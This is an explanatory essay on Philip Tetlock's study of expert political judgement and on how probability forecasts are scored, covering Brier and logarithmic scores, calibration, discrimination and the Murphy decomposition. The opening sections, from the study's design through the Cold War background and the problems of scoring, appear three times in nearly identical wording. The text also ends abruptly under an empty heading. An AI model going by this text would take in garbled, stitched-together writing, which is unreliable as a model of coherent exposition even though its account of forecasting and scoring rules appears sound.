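# Tetlock's study of expert political judgement and how to measure an expert's judgement

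## What Tetlock tested and how

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent four decades studying how well people predict political events. Starting in the mid-1980s, he asked 284 experts on politics and economics to give numerical probabilities for future events, then scored their answers against what happened. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment: How Good Is It? How Can We Know?* *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the study as the first large-scale forecasting exercise in geopolitics. On average, the experts did slightly better than if they had given every listed outcome the same probability. They did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that events will happen about as often as they have in the past.

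During the Brexit campaign, the British politician Michael Gove cited Tetlock's findings as grounds for doubting the experts on the other side, as Tetlock recalled in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine. Tetlock thinks Gove and others made too much of the findings. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that people eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. How much we can conclude from the study depends on how Tetlock ran it.

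### The Cold War dispute behind the study

In 1984 Tetlock had just got tenure at the University of California, Berkeley, and wanted to use it for something worthwhile. The Soviet Union's old leaders were dying one after another, and American analysts disagreed bitterly about what would come next. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a public interview, he recalls two main camps: liberals, who feared that Ronald Reagan's hard line would drive Moscow back towards something like Stalinism and possibly into a nuclear war, and conservatives, who thought that the West could contain the Soviet system but should not expect it to change.

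The journalist David Epstein writes in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) that Tetlock, at 30, was by far the most junior member of a committee on which renowned experts discussed Soviet intentions and American policy. The experts spoke with authority, flatly contradicted one another and did not change their views when someone raised a counterargument. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, asks what the word "expert" means if people with the best credentials disagree this much about matters this important.

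Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985 and began the reforms that ended, six years later, in the break-up of the Soviet Union. Neither conservatives nor liberals had foreseen this, but both felt that events had proved them right. Conservatives said that Western pressure had forced the change, while liberals said that the Soviet economy was crumbling and the change would have come anyway. In *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock (2012) calls this an "outcome irrelevant learning situation", a term he borrows from another psychologist for cases where people draw the lesson they wanted to draw, whatever happens. Analysts who had failed to foresee Gorbachev could explain him fluently a few years later. This gap made Tetlock want to record experts' expectations before the event.

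### Why political judgement is hard to score

Recording expectations is hard because most political commentary contains nothing that a later observer could mark right or wrong. Tetlock and colleagues point out that listeners may take "this might happen" to mean a chance as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. If a pundit warns that a tax rise "could" bring on a devastating recession within six months, six good months would not prove the warning wrong.

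Sharper wording removes that problem but leaves others. Many political claims are about a world that never existed. Anyone who credits Reagan with winning the Cold War is assuming something about how the Soviet Union would have fared if Jimmy Carter had won a second term in 1980 and Walter Mondale had then served two terms. Nobody can rerun history to check. The same problem arises with the Cuban missile crisis, an example Tetlock (2005) uses in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book. Knowing how the crisis ended doesn't settle how well John F. Kennedy handled it. His admirers see great skill, critics on the left think he gambled and got lucky, and critics on the right think he gave away more than he had to.

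Political judgements also involve values. Whether Harry Truman was right to use atomic bombs in 1945 depends partly on a guess about how soon Japan would have surrendered after a demonstration blast, and partly on the weight a person gives to American and Japanese lives. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, some supporters admitted that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's weapons but called it the right mistake to make, since underestimating him would have been worse. Inspectors can count weapons, but they cannot determine which of the two errors a government should have feared more.

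Some of Tetlock's reviewers concluded that the topic was unfit for science and that he should drop it. The strong form of their position is that each worldview must be judged by its own assumptions. Tetlock replies that this would stop anyone from preferring an econometric model to an astrological chart, which seems to me a fair reductio.

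## What Tetlock tested and how

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent four decades studying how well people predict political events. Starting in the mid-1980s, he asked 284 experts on politics and economics to give numerical probabilities for future events, then scored their answers against what happened. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment: How Good Is It? How Can We Know?* *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the study as the first large-scale forecasting exercise in geopolitics. On average, the experts' forecasts were slightly more accurate than giving every listed outcome the same chance, but less accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that events will happen about as often as they have before.

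The British politician Michael Gove cited Tetlock's findings during the Brexit campaign as a reason to doubt the experts on the other side, as Tetlock recalled in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine. Tetlock thinks such readers made too much of the findings. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain that people eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. What we can conclude from the study depends on how Tetlock ran it.

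### The Cold War dispute behind the study

In 1984 Tetlock had just got tenure at the University of California, Berkeley, and wanted to use it for something worthwhile. The Soviet Union's old leaders were dying one after another, and American analysts disagreed bitterly about what would follow. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a public interview, he recalls the two main camps. Liberals feared that Ronald Reagan's hard line would drive Moscow back towards something like Stalinism, and possibly into a nuclear war. Conservatives thought the West could contain the Soviet system but should not expect it to change.

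The journalist David Epstein writes in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) that Tetlock, at 30, was by far the most junior member of a committee on which renowned experts discussed Soviet intentions and American policy. The experts spoke with authority, flatly contradicted one another and did not change their minds when someone raised a counterargument. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, asks what the word "expert" means if people with the best credentials disagree this much about matters this important.

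Then Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985 and began reforms that ended in the country's break-up six years later. Neither camp had seen that coming, yet both felt that events had proved them right. Conservatives said that Western pressure had forced the change, while liberals said that the Soviet economy was crumbling and the change would have come anyway. In *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock (2012) uses another psychologist's term for this, an "outcome irrelevant learning situation", in which people draw the lesson they wanted to draw whatever happens. Analysts who had failed to foresee Gorbachev's reforms could explain them fluently a few years later, which made Tetlock want to record experts' expectations before the event.

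### Why political judgement is hard to score

Recording expectations is hard because a lot of political commentary is too vague to be judged right or wrong later. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "this might happen" can mean a chance as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. If a pundit warns that a tax rise "could" cause a devastating recession within six months, six good months would not prove the warning wrong.

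Sharper wording removes that problem but leaves others. Many political claims depend on what would have happened if events had gone differently. Anyone who credits Reagan with winning the Cold War assumes something about how the Soviet Union would have fared if Jimmy Carter had won a second term in 1980 and Walter Mondale had then served two terms. Nobody can rerun history to check. The Cuban missile crisis, which Tetlock (2005) uses as an example in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book, raises the same difficulty. John F. Kennedy's admirers think he handled it with great skill. Critics on the left think he gambled and got lucky, and critics on the right think he gave away more than he had to. They all know how the crisis ended, but that doesn't settle their disagreement.

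Political judgements also depend on values. A person's view of whether Harry Truman was right to use atomic bombs in 1945 depends partly on a guess about how soon Japan would have surrendered after a demonstration blast, and partly on the weight that person gives to American and Japanese lives. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, some supporters admitted that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but called it the right mistake to make, since underestimating him would have been worse. Inspectors can count weapons, but they can't determine which of the two errors a government should have feared more.

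Some reviewers told Tetlock that all this made the topic unfit for science. The strongest relativists hold that outsiders may judge a worldview only by its own assumptions. Tetlock replies that this rule would stop anyone from preferring an econometric model to an astrological chart. He accepts a milder version, that no verdict on a politician's or analyst's judgement will ever be free of political controversy, but he doesn't think this is a reason to let everyone grade their own judgement.

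### Two kinds of test

Tetlock set aside the moral and counterfactual parts of good judgement that he could not capture and tested two things that he could. A *correspondence test* checks whether judgements match the world. A *coherence test* checks whether they fit together logically, and Tetlock includes here whether people revise their beliefs properly when new evidence comes in. In his words, good judges should "get it right" and "think the right way".

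Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that a government will fall within five years and a 20% chance that it will fall within ten. Those answers fail a coherence test, since any government that falls within five years has also fallen within ten. The assessor can see this without knowing what happened to the government. If the expert instead says 30% and 40%, the answers are consistent but may still be badly wrong. Only a correspondence test, which compares many such forecasts with what happened, can show whether the expert's probabilities bear any relation to events.

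Tetlock scored experts' predictions against what happened, which is a test of correspondence. He also looked at what experts concluded when a prediction failed, whether they held evidence for and against their views to the same standard, and whether their answers about what might have happened were consistent with one another. The famous results are mostly correspondence results, and Tetlock designed the forecasting exercise to produce them.

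## What Tetlock tested and how

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who has spent four decades studying how well people predict political events. Starting in the mid-1980s, he asked 284 experts on politics and economics to put numerical chances on future events, then scored their answers against what happened. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment: How Good Is It? How Can We Know?* Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe the study in *Forecasting Tournaments* as the first large-scale forecasting exercise in geopolitics. On average, the experts' forecasts were slightly more accurate than giving every listed outcome the same chance, but less accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that things will happen about as often as they have before.

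Tetlock recalled in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that the British politician Michael Gove cited the findings during the Brexit campaign as grounds for doubting the experts on the other side. But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that people eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

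### The Cold War dispute behind the study

In 1984 Tetlock had just got tenure at the University of California, Berkeley, and was looking for a worthwhile project. The Soviet Union's old leaders were dying, and American analysts disagreed bitterly about what would come next. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a public interview, he recalls two main camps. Liberals feared that Ronald Reagan's hard line would drive Moscow back towards something like Stalinism, and possibly into a nuclear war. Conservatives thought the West could contain the Soviet system but should not expect it to change.

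The journalist David Epstein, in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), describes Tetlock at 30 as by far the most junior member of a committee on which renowned experts discussed Soviet intentions and American policy. The experts spoke with authority, flatly contradicted one another and held to their views when someone raised a counterargument. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, raises the question of what the word "expert" means if people with the best credentials disagree this much about matters this large.

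Then Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985 and began reforms that ended in the country's break-up six years later. Neither camp had seen that coming, yet both felt that events had proved them right. Conservatives said that Western pressure had forced the change. Liberals said that the Soviet economy was crumbling and the change would have come anyway. In *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock (2012) uses another psychologist's term for this, an "outcome irrelevant learning situation", in which people draw the lesson they wanted to draw whatever happens. Analysts who had failed to foresee Gorbachev's reforms could explain them fluently a few years later, and this gap made Tetlock want to record experts' expectations before the event.

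### Why political judgement is hard to score

Recording expectations is hard because a lot of political commentary can't later be marked right or wrong. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "this might happen" can mean a chance as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. If a pundit warns that a tax rise "could" cause a devastating recession within six months, the warning isn't refuted if the economy does well over that period.

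Sharper wording removes that problem but leaves others. Many political claims depend on what would have happened if history had gone differently, which nobody can check. Anyone who credits Reagan with winning the Cold War is assuming something about how the Soviet Union would have fared if Jimmy Carter had won a second term in 1980 and Walter Mondale had then served two terms. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of Tetlock's book (2005), uses the Cuban missile crisis as an example of the same difficulty. John F. Kennedy's admirers think he handled it with great skill, while critics on the left think he gambled and got lucky, and critics on the right think he conceded more than he had to. Knowing how the crisis ended doesn't settle their disagreement.

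Political judgements also involve values. Whether Harry Truman was right to use atomic bombs in 1945 depends partly on a guess about how soon Japan would have surrendered after a demonstration blast, and partly on how much a person values American and Japanese lives. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, some supporters admitted that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but called it the right mistake to make, since underestimating him would have been worse. Inspectors can count weapons, but they can't determine which of the two errors a government should have feared more.

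Some reviewers told Tetlock that all this made the topic unfit for science. The strongest relativists hold that outsiders may judge a worldview only by its own assumptions. Tetlock replies that this rule would stop anyone from preferring an econometric model to an astrological chart. He accepts the milder claim that no verdict on a person's political judgement will ever be free of political controversy, but he doesn't think this is a reason to let everyone score their own judgement.

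### Two kinds of test

Tetlock accepted that he could not capture every moral and counterfactual side of good judgement, and tested two things that he could. In his plain terms, good judges should "get it right" and "think the right way". A *correspondence test* checks the first, whether judgements match the world. A *coherence test* checks the second, whether judgements fit together logically, which for Tetlock includes whether people revise their beliefs when new evidence comes in.

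Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that a government will fall within five years and a 20% chance that it will fall within ten. Those answers fail a coherence test, because any government that falls within five years has also fallen within ten. An assessor can see this without knowing what happened to the government. If the expert had said 30% and 40%, the answers would be consistent but could still be badly wrong. Checking that requires a correspondence test, which compares many such forecasts with what happened.

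Tetlock used measures of both correspondence and coherence. He scored experts' predictions against what happened. He also examined what experts concluded when a prediction failed, whether they weighed evidence even-handedly, and whether their answers about what might have been were consistent with one another. The best-known results come from the prediction scores.

An expert who scores badly can still protest that the question missed the subtleties of the case, or that the forecast was right in some deeper sense. Tetlock's solution was to ask large numbers of experts large numbers of questions and apply the same scoring rule to everyone, so that the oddities of single cases would cancel out. This works for bad luck that affects all sides, but it doesn't correct for a set of questions that consistently favours one side, so the results depend heavily on which questions he asked.

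### The experts and their subjects

Tetlock recruited people from universities, government and think tanks whose work involved some forecasting. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, from a 2011 exchange to which Tetlock contributed, lists economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. The participants were highly educated and averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialities. Tetlock started with specialists on the Soviet Union, with help from colleagues at Berkeley and elsewhere, and expanded the exercises as he gained more support. The MacArthur Foundation backed the work he did in 1988.

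The participants were all volunteers, and they were wary enough that Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to secure their cooperation. As a result, nobody can look up how a well-known expert did. Tetlock also offered no public ranking, and he and his colleagues acknowledge that he did not design the study to bring out people's best work. Anonymity probably removed a reason to posture but also a reason to try hard. The participants might have scored better in a contest with their reputations at stake.

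Tetlock asked experts about changes of leader, government policy, economic indicators and conflict within and between states. For example, he asked whether there would be open war on the Korean peninsula, whether Quebec would secede from Canada, and whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. The main questions had time horizons of one, three or five years. Experts answered some questions inside their own field and some outside it, which let Tetlock compare a specialist with an equally educated outsider on the same event. He also tried to avoid questions that the experts would find dumb, which the economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), thinks made the test harder.

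### One question in full

Most questions offered three outcomes: no change, more of something, or less of it. For example, after an election a government might keep its position, strengthen it or lose it. Experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of the book, gives economic growth as another example. The growth bands below come from that summary, but the country, year and ratings are illustrative.

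**How fast will Canada's GDP grow in 1995?**

| Outcome | Type of outcome | Expert's rating (0 to 10) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.75% | Less | 2 | 0.2 |
| From 1.75% to 3.25% | No change | 5 | 0.5 |
| Above 3.25% | More | 3 | 0.3 |

The three outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping, so the ratings must add up to 10. Each rating divided by ten is a *probability forecast*, a stated chance, from 0 to 1, that a precisely described event will happen by a given date. The question *resolves* when the growth figure comes out. That figure is the *ground truth*, the actual outcome against which the assessor scores the forecast. If growth turns out to be 2.4%, this expert will have given a probability of 0.5 to the outcome that happened and a total of 0.5 to the other two.

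Whether that is any good depends on how well a person could have done without expertise, so the study needed *baselines*. A baseline is a simple method whose score an expert must beat to show added value. The crudest one here is the *equal guess*, which gives each outcome a probability of one third and which Tetlock nicknamed the dart-throwing chimp. A tougher one uses the *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable cases. If growth had landed in the middle band in six of the last ten years, this method would give the middle band a probability of 0.6, without using any other information about Canada.

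The precise wording of questions matters as much as the numbers. Tetlock's standard is that a clairvoyant should be able to answer a question without asking what the researchers meant. In a side exercise, he asked how likely various countries were to declare officially that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. India had exploded a device in 1974 but had made no such declaration, so the question about India was still open in 1988.

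The rating scale had only eleven steps, so an expert who thought something had a 3% chance had to choose between 0 and 0.1. Some participants complained about this in the side exercises on nuclear weapons and borders, where 65% of answers were zero. The coarse scale should have mattered less in the main study, where Tetlock did not concentrate on such rare events.

### The dates and the two counts

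Accounts of the study usually say it lasted twenty years. Tetlock ran his first forecasting tournaments before Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, which fits his recollection that he started in 1984. He says the book is based on large sets of data collected in 1988 and 1992. Tetlock and colleagues report that most of the forecasts could be scored by 2003. The twenty years therefore run from the first small tournaments to the last outcomes of the main study, and much of that time was spent waiting for outcomes. A few extra questions from 1988 and 1997 ran far longer. Some resolved only in 2022, and one about nuclear war stays open until 2097.

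Sources give different figures for the size of the study. Epstein reports 82,361 probability estimates, Cato Unbound gives some 28,000 predictions, and Tetlock wrote "about 29,000" in 2014. The most likely explanation is that the largest figure is the number of individual ratings and the smaller ones are the number of questions answered. A question with three outcomes produces three ratings, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450, or a little under a hundred questions per expert.

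The smaller count, 28,000, is the better measure of how much evidence there is. An expert's ratings of two of the three outcomes determine the third, so the three ratings are not separate tests. Even 28,000 somewhat overstates the evidence, because many experts were forecasting the same events and one surprise could make many of their forecasts wrong at once.

### What earlier research led people to expect

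The idea of testing experts against simple rules was thirty years old when Tetlock began. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about twenty studies that had tried to predict what people would do, such as whether a student would succeed or a parolee would reoffend. The studies compared clinical prediction, in which a trained person weighs up the case in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the facts on file. In nearly every study, the formula did at least as well as the trained person. Robyn Dawes later argued that people predict less accurately than even models that merely copy their own way of judging. Such a model applies the expert's rule more consistently than the expert does.

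It wasn't obvious that this would carry over to world politics. Meehl's clinicians saw many similar cases with much the same facts recorded for each, and a formula needs that kind of regularity, but there was only one Soviet Union to study. Still, when Tetlock described the project to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in Berkeley in 1988, Kahneman said that the average expert in the study would have a hard time beating an attentive reader of the *New York Times*. Tetlock has since called that "more or less, an accurate summary of the data".

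## How to score probability forecasts

To check Kahneman's guess, Tetlock needed a rule for turning thousands of probability forecasts into a number for each expert. The usual rule is the *quadratic score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and which many authors call the Brier score. Counting right and wrong answers doesn't work, because an expert who gives an event a 70% chance isn't simply wrong if it doesn't happen, and one who gives it a 51% chance hasn't shown much skill if it does.

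### The quadratic score

A forecast on a yes-or-no question scores (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability of yes, and x is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. A person's quadratic score is the average of these squares over all their forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

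Published scores come on two scales, which causes a lot of confusion. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every listed outcome, so a yes-or-no question counts twice, while the other scale counts it once. Tetlock's slides *How much better can we get* use the doubled scale, on which a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.50. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) explains that the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015, also summed over outcomes. A score of 0.3 is worse than always saying 0.5 on the single scale, where that earns 0.25, but much better on the doubled scale, where it earns 0.50.

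When there are more than two outcomes, it is natural to sum over all of them. The expert in the example, who gave the three bands of Canadian growth probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, scores 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38 if growth lands in the middle band. A forecast that gives each band the same probability scores 0.67.

### Why honest reporting gives the best expected score

Suppose the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster reports p. With probability q the event happens and the forecast scores (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't, and the forecast scores p². The expected score is therefore

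q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot control q(1 − q). The other part, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so reporting q gives the lowest expected score. The same algebra applies when q is the chance the forecaster believes in, whether or not that belief is correct. Someone who believes in a 70% chance expects to score 0.21 by saying 0.7 and 0.30 by saying 1, so overstating their confidence worsens their expected score.

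Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1. Everyone who thought an event more likely than not would do best to call it certain. Statisticians call a rule *strictly proper* if reporting one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Trading profits lack this property. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, uses the quadratic score partly because a trader can raise profits by betting heavily on near-certain events without predicting anything well.

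The guarantee covers people who want a good expected score, but not necessarily people who want to win. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a football prediction contest in the mathematics department at York. He was leading with a few games to go, so he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. People in second or third place have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate their probabilities. MacKay advises collecting all forecasts in advance and making any bonus proportional to the score. Tetlock's anonymous experts had little reason to distort their forecasts in these ways.

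### Calibration and discrimination

A quadratic score is hard to interpret on its own because it includes q(1 − q). A person who knows that a coin is fair still scores 0.25 on every toss. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate the difficulty of the events from the forecaster's calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't.

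To calculate them, put forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. The symbols are:

- N is the total number of forecasts, and Nₖ is the number in group k.
- pₖ is the probability that the forecaster stated for every event in group k.
- oₖ is the share of events in group k that happened.
- b is the share of all N events that happened.

The average score then splits exactly:

score = b(1 − b) + calibration error − discrimination

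calibration error = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

discrimination = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(oₖ − b)²

Here Σ is the sum over all the groups. The average score within group k is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ), by the same algebra as for honest reporting. Averaging the first term over the groups gives the calibration error. Averaging the second gives b(1 − b) minus the spread of the group frequencies around b, and that spread is the discrimination.

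Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a probability of 0.8 and six of them happen, then gives ten other events a probability of 0.2 and two of them happen. Eight of the twenty events happened, so b = 0.4 and b(1 − b) = 0.24. The 0.8 group is off by 0.2 and the 0.2 group is exactly right, so the calibration error is ½(0.2²) + ½(0²) = 0.02. The group frequencies, 0.6 and 0.2, each differ from b by 0.2, so the discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The score is 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22.

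The table compares this forecaster with others facing the same twenty events.

| What the forecaster says | Calibration error | Discrimination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 every time | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 for the first ten, 0.2 for the rest | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 for the first ten, 0.2 for the rest | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 1 for the first ten, 0 for the rest | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

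The person who always says 0.4, a type Collins calls a fence sitter, is perfectly calibrated but never discriminates. A government that wants to know which of twenty countries to worry about would learn nothing from these forecasts. The bold forecaster, who says only 1 or 0, sorts the events usefully, since those given a 1 happened three times as often as those given a 0. This forecaster still gets a worse quadratic score than the fence sitter because of overconfidence. Many users would prefer the bold forecaster anyway, because once they had learned from the track record that this person's "certain" means about 60%, they could correct the numbers themselves. Correcting the fence sitter's numbers would not help, because they are all the same.

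In Murphy's formula, discrimination depends on how forecasters group the events, not on the probabilities they give each group. This is why the last three forecasters in the table all have a discrimination of 0.04. Forecasts closer to the ends of the scale don't earn more discrimination, although Collins also writes that they do. Somebody who said 0.2 for the first ten events and 0.8 for the rest would get 0.04 as well, despite having the direction wrong, but would have a calibration error of 0.26.

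### The standard indices

Researchers usually report these quantities as indices. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) calculated them for 1,514 forecasts that one strategic intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011, and compared the results with Tetlock's. By coincidence, the forecast events had the same b(1 − b) as the worked example.

| Index | How to calculate it | Worked example | Intelligence unit |
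|---|---|---|---|
| Variability | b(1 − b) | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| Calibration index | Calibration error, as above | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Discrimination index | Discrimination, as above | 0.04 | 0.182 |
| Normalised discrimination | Discrimination divided by variability | 17% | 76% |
| Signed confidence | Average of pₖ − oₖ above 0.5 and of oₖ − pₖ below 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.076 |

Normalised discrimination is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. It runs from 0 to 100%, because discrimination can never exceed variability. Mandel and Barnes put Tetlock's best forecasters at about 20%, not far above the forecaster in the worked example. The intelligence unit's 76% is remarkable, but the unit was answering different questions, and dividing by variability adjusts only for how often the events happened, not for how foreseeable they were.

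The signed index shows the direction of the gaps, which the calibration index hides by squaring them. A positive value means overconfidence, as with Tetlock's experts, and a negative value means underconfidence, as with the analysts. The square root of the calibration index gives the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency, which was 12.7 percentage points for the analysts and about a third larger for Tetlock's experts.

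Mandel and Barnes then applied one formula to push every analyst forecast away from 0.5, the opposite of the correction a bold forecaster needs. A forecast of 0.75 became about 0.92, and the typical gap fell to 4.2 points. They tuned and tested the formula on the same forecasts, so new forecasts would probably improve by less. Still, the result shows that an assessor can easily repair calibration when the errors are all in the same direction.

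A *skill score* combines both qualities by measuring the improvement over someone who always states b. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), a weather study, gives it as discrimination minus calibration error, all divided by b(1 − b). For the worked example that is 0.02 / 0.24, or about 8%. MacKay warns against using such scores to compare people who faced different events. For example, b(1 − b) is 0.25 where rain falls on half of all days and 0.09 where it falls on one day in ten. Being off by 0.1 worsens the quadratic score by 0.01 in both places, but it lowers the skill score by 4 percentage points in the wet place and 11 in the dry one.

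Merkle and Steyvers note in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that Tetlock's technical appendix contains many further adjustments to the standard scores. These adjustments include allowances for difficulty, values and near misses, which matter most when experts contest a bad result.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the quadratic score is the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, and lower is again better. The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes.

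| Probability given to what happened | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0 | 1 | Infinite |

Under the quadratic score, an error of a given size adds the same expected penalty anywhere on the probability scale. Forecasting 1% when the true chance is 5% adds 0.0016, and so does forecasting 46% when the true chance is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about thirteen times as much as the second.

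The better scoring rule depends on what people will do with the forecasts. If a foreign ministry will evacuate an embassy once the chance of war passes 2%, the difference between 1% and 5% changes its decision, but the difference between 46% and 50% does not. Every strictly proper score is equivalent to a weighted average over such thresholds. As *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains, the quadratic score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives increasing weight to those near 0 and 1. An assessor who cares about rare disasters therefore has a good reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

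In the long run, the quadratic and logarithmic scores both put a forecaster who knows the true chances first. But Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and every real expert is imperfect. Merkle and Steyvers compared the two scores for ten volunteers on a public forecasting website who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The volunteer in fourth place on the quadratic score came first on the logarithmic score, while the one in third place came last after making extreme forecasts that turned out wrong.

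Ten people is a tiny sample, and earlier studies had found that the popular rules give similar rankings. But the result doesn't come from a single outlier, since removing the volunteer who fell from third to last raises the correlation only to about 0.38.

With three or more outcomes, the rules can rank forecasts differently for another reason. MacKay imagines two forecasts for a football match that Brazil goes on to win. One gives 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and the other gives 55%, 45% and 0. The logarithmic score ranks the second higher because it put more probability on what happened. The quadratic score ranks the first higher because it also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability between the outcomes that didn't happen. MacKay finds that rather unfair. The problem doesn't arise with only two outcomes, but most of Tetlock's questions had three.

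Even so, the quadratic score suits Tetlock's data better. His experts could answer 0, and in the side exercises they often did. If an expert gave 0 to even one event that then happened, their logarithmic score would be infinitely bad, and no later success could offset it. Assessors often avoid this by treating anything below some floor, such as 0.001, as if it were the floor. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of training language models to forecast, shows that the floored rule is no longer proper. A person who thinks an event has a chance of 0.0005 does slightly better by saying 0, since the penalty for being wrong is the same. The distortion is tiny with a floor that low, but it grows if the assessor raises the floor to reduce the penalties. Among current forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the quadratic score and Metaculus the logarithmic one.

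### What goes wrong when unlike forecasts are pooled

Murphy's decomposition was designed for forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain tomorrow. Political forecasters answer questions about elections, inflation and wars, and pooling these questions can make the decomposition's indices badly misleading.

Suppose a forecaster answers 50 questions about whether a country will have a coup and 50 about whether a government will survive the year. The answer turns out to be yes for 10% of the coup questions and 90% of the survival questions. The forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 for every coup question and 0.9 for every survival question. When pooled, these forecasts have perfect calibration and a normalised discrimination of 64%, more than three times the figure for Tetlock's best forecasters. But the forecaster can't distinguish between countries on either subject, and only knows that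 coups are rare and governments usually last.

Pooling forecasts across topics can also hide errors. If a forecaster gives every event a probability of 0.5, and the events happen 20% of the time on one topic and 80% of the time on an equally large second topic, the pooled calibration is perfect even though the calibration on each topic is poor.

The decomposition also depends on how the questions are worded. "Will the government fall?" and "Will the government survive?" are the same question and get the same quadratic score, but switching from one to the other can change the components of that score. Suppose we reverse the wording of the ten questions that got 0.2 in the worked example. The forecaster now says 0.8 to all twenty questions, and 14 of the events happen. The score is still 0.22, but b(1 − b) is now 0.21, the calibration error is 0.01, and the discrimination has dropped from 0.04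 to zero. Tetlock usually offered "no change", "more" and "less" as answers, which limits this problem by giving the answers a common meaning across topics, though a base rate for "more" that covers both inflation and defence spending is still an odd quantity.

When questions stay open for different lengths of time, a forecaster's overall score depends on whether it is averaged over days or over questions. In the tournament that the Good Judgment Project entered, competitors updated their forecasts daily, and some questions stayed open for months while others closed within a week. If one question runs for 180 days at an average score of 0.5 and another for 20 days at 0.1, the overall score is 0.46 averaged over days and 0.30 averaged over questions. A study of disease forecasts, *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, had the same imbalance,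 with some questions running up to 40 times longer than others. The study divided each question's weight by its number of forecasts before measuring calibration.

### Merkle and Hartman's weighted decomposition

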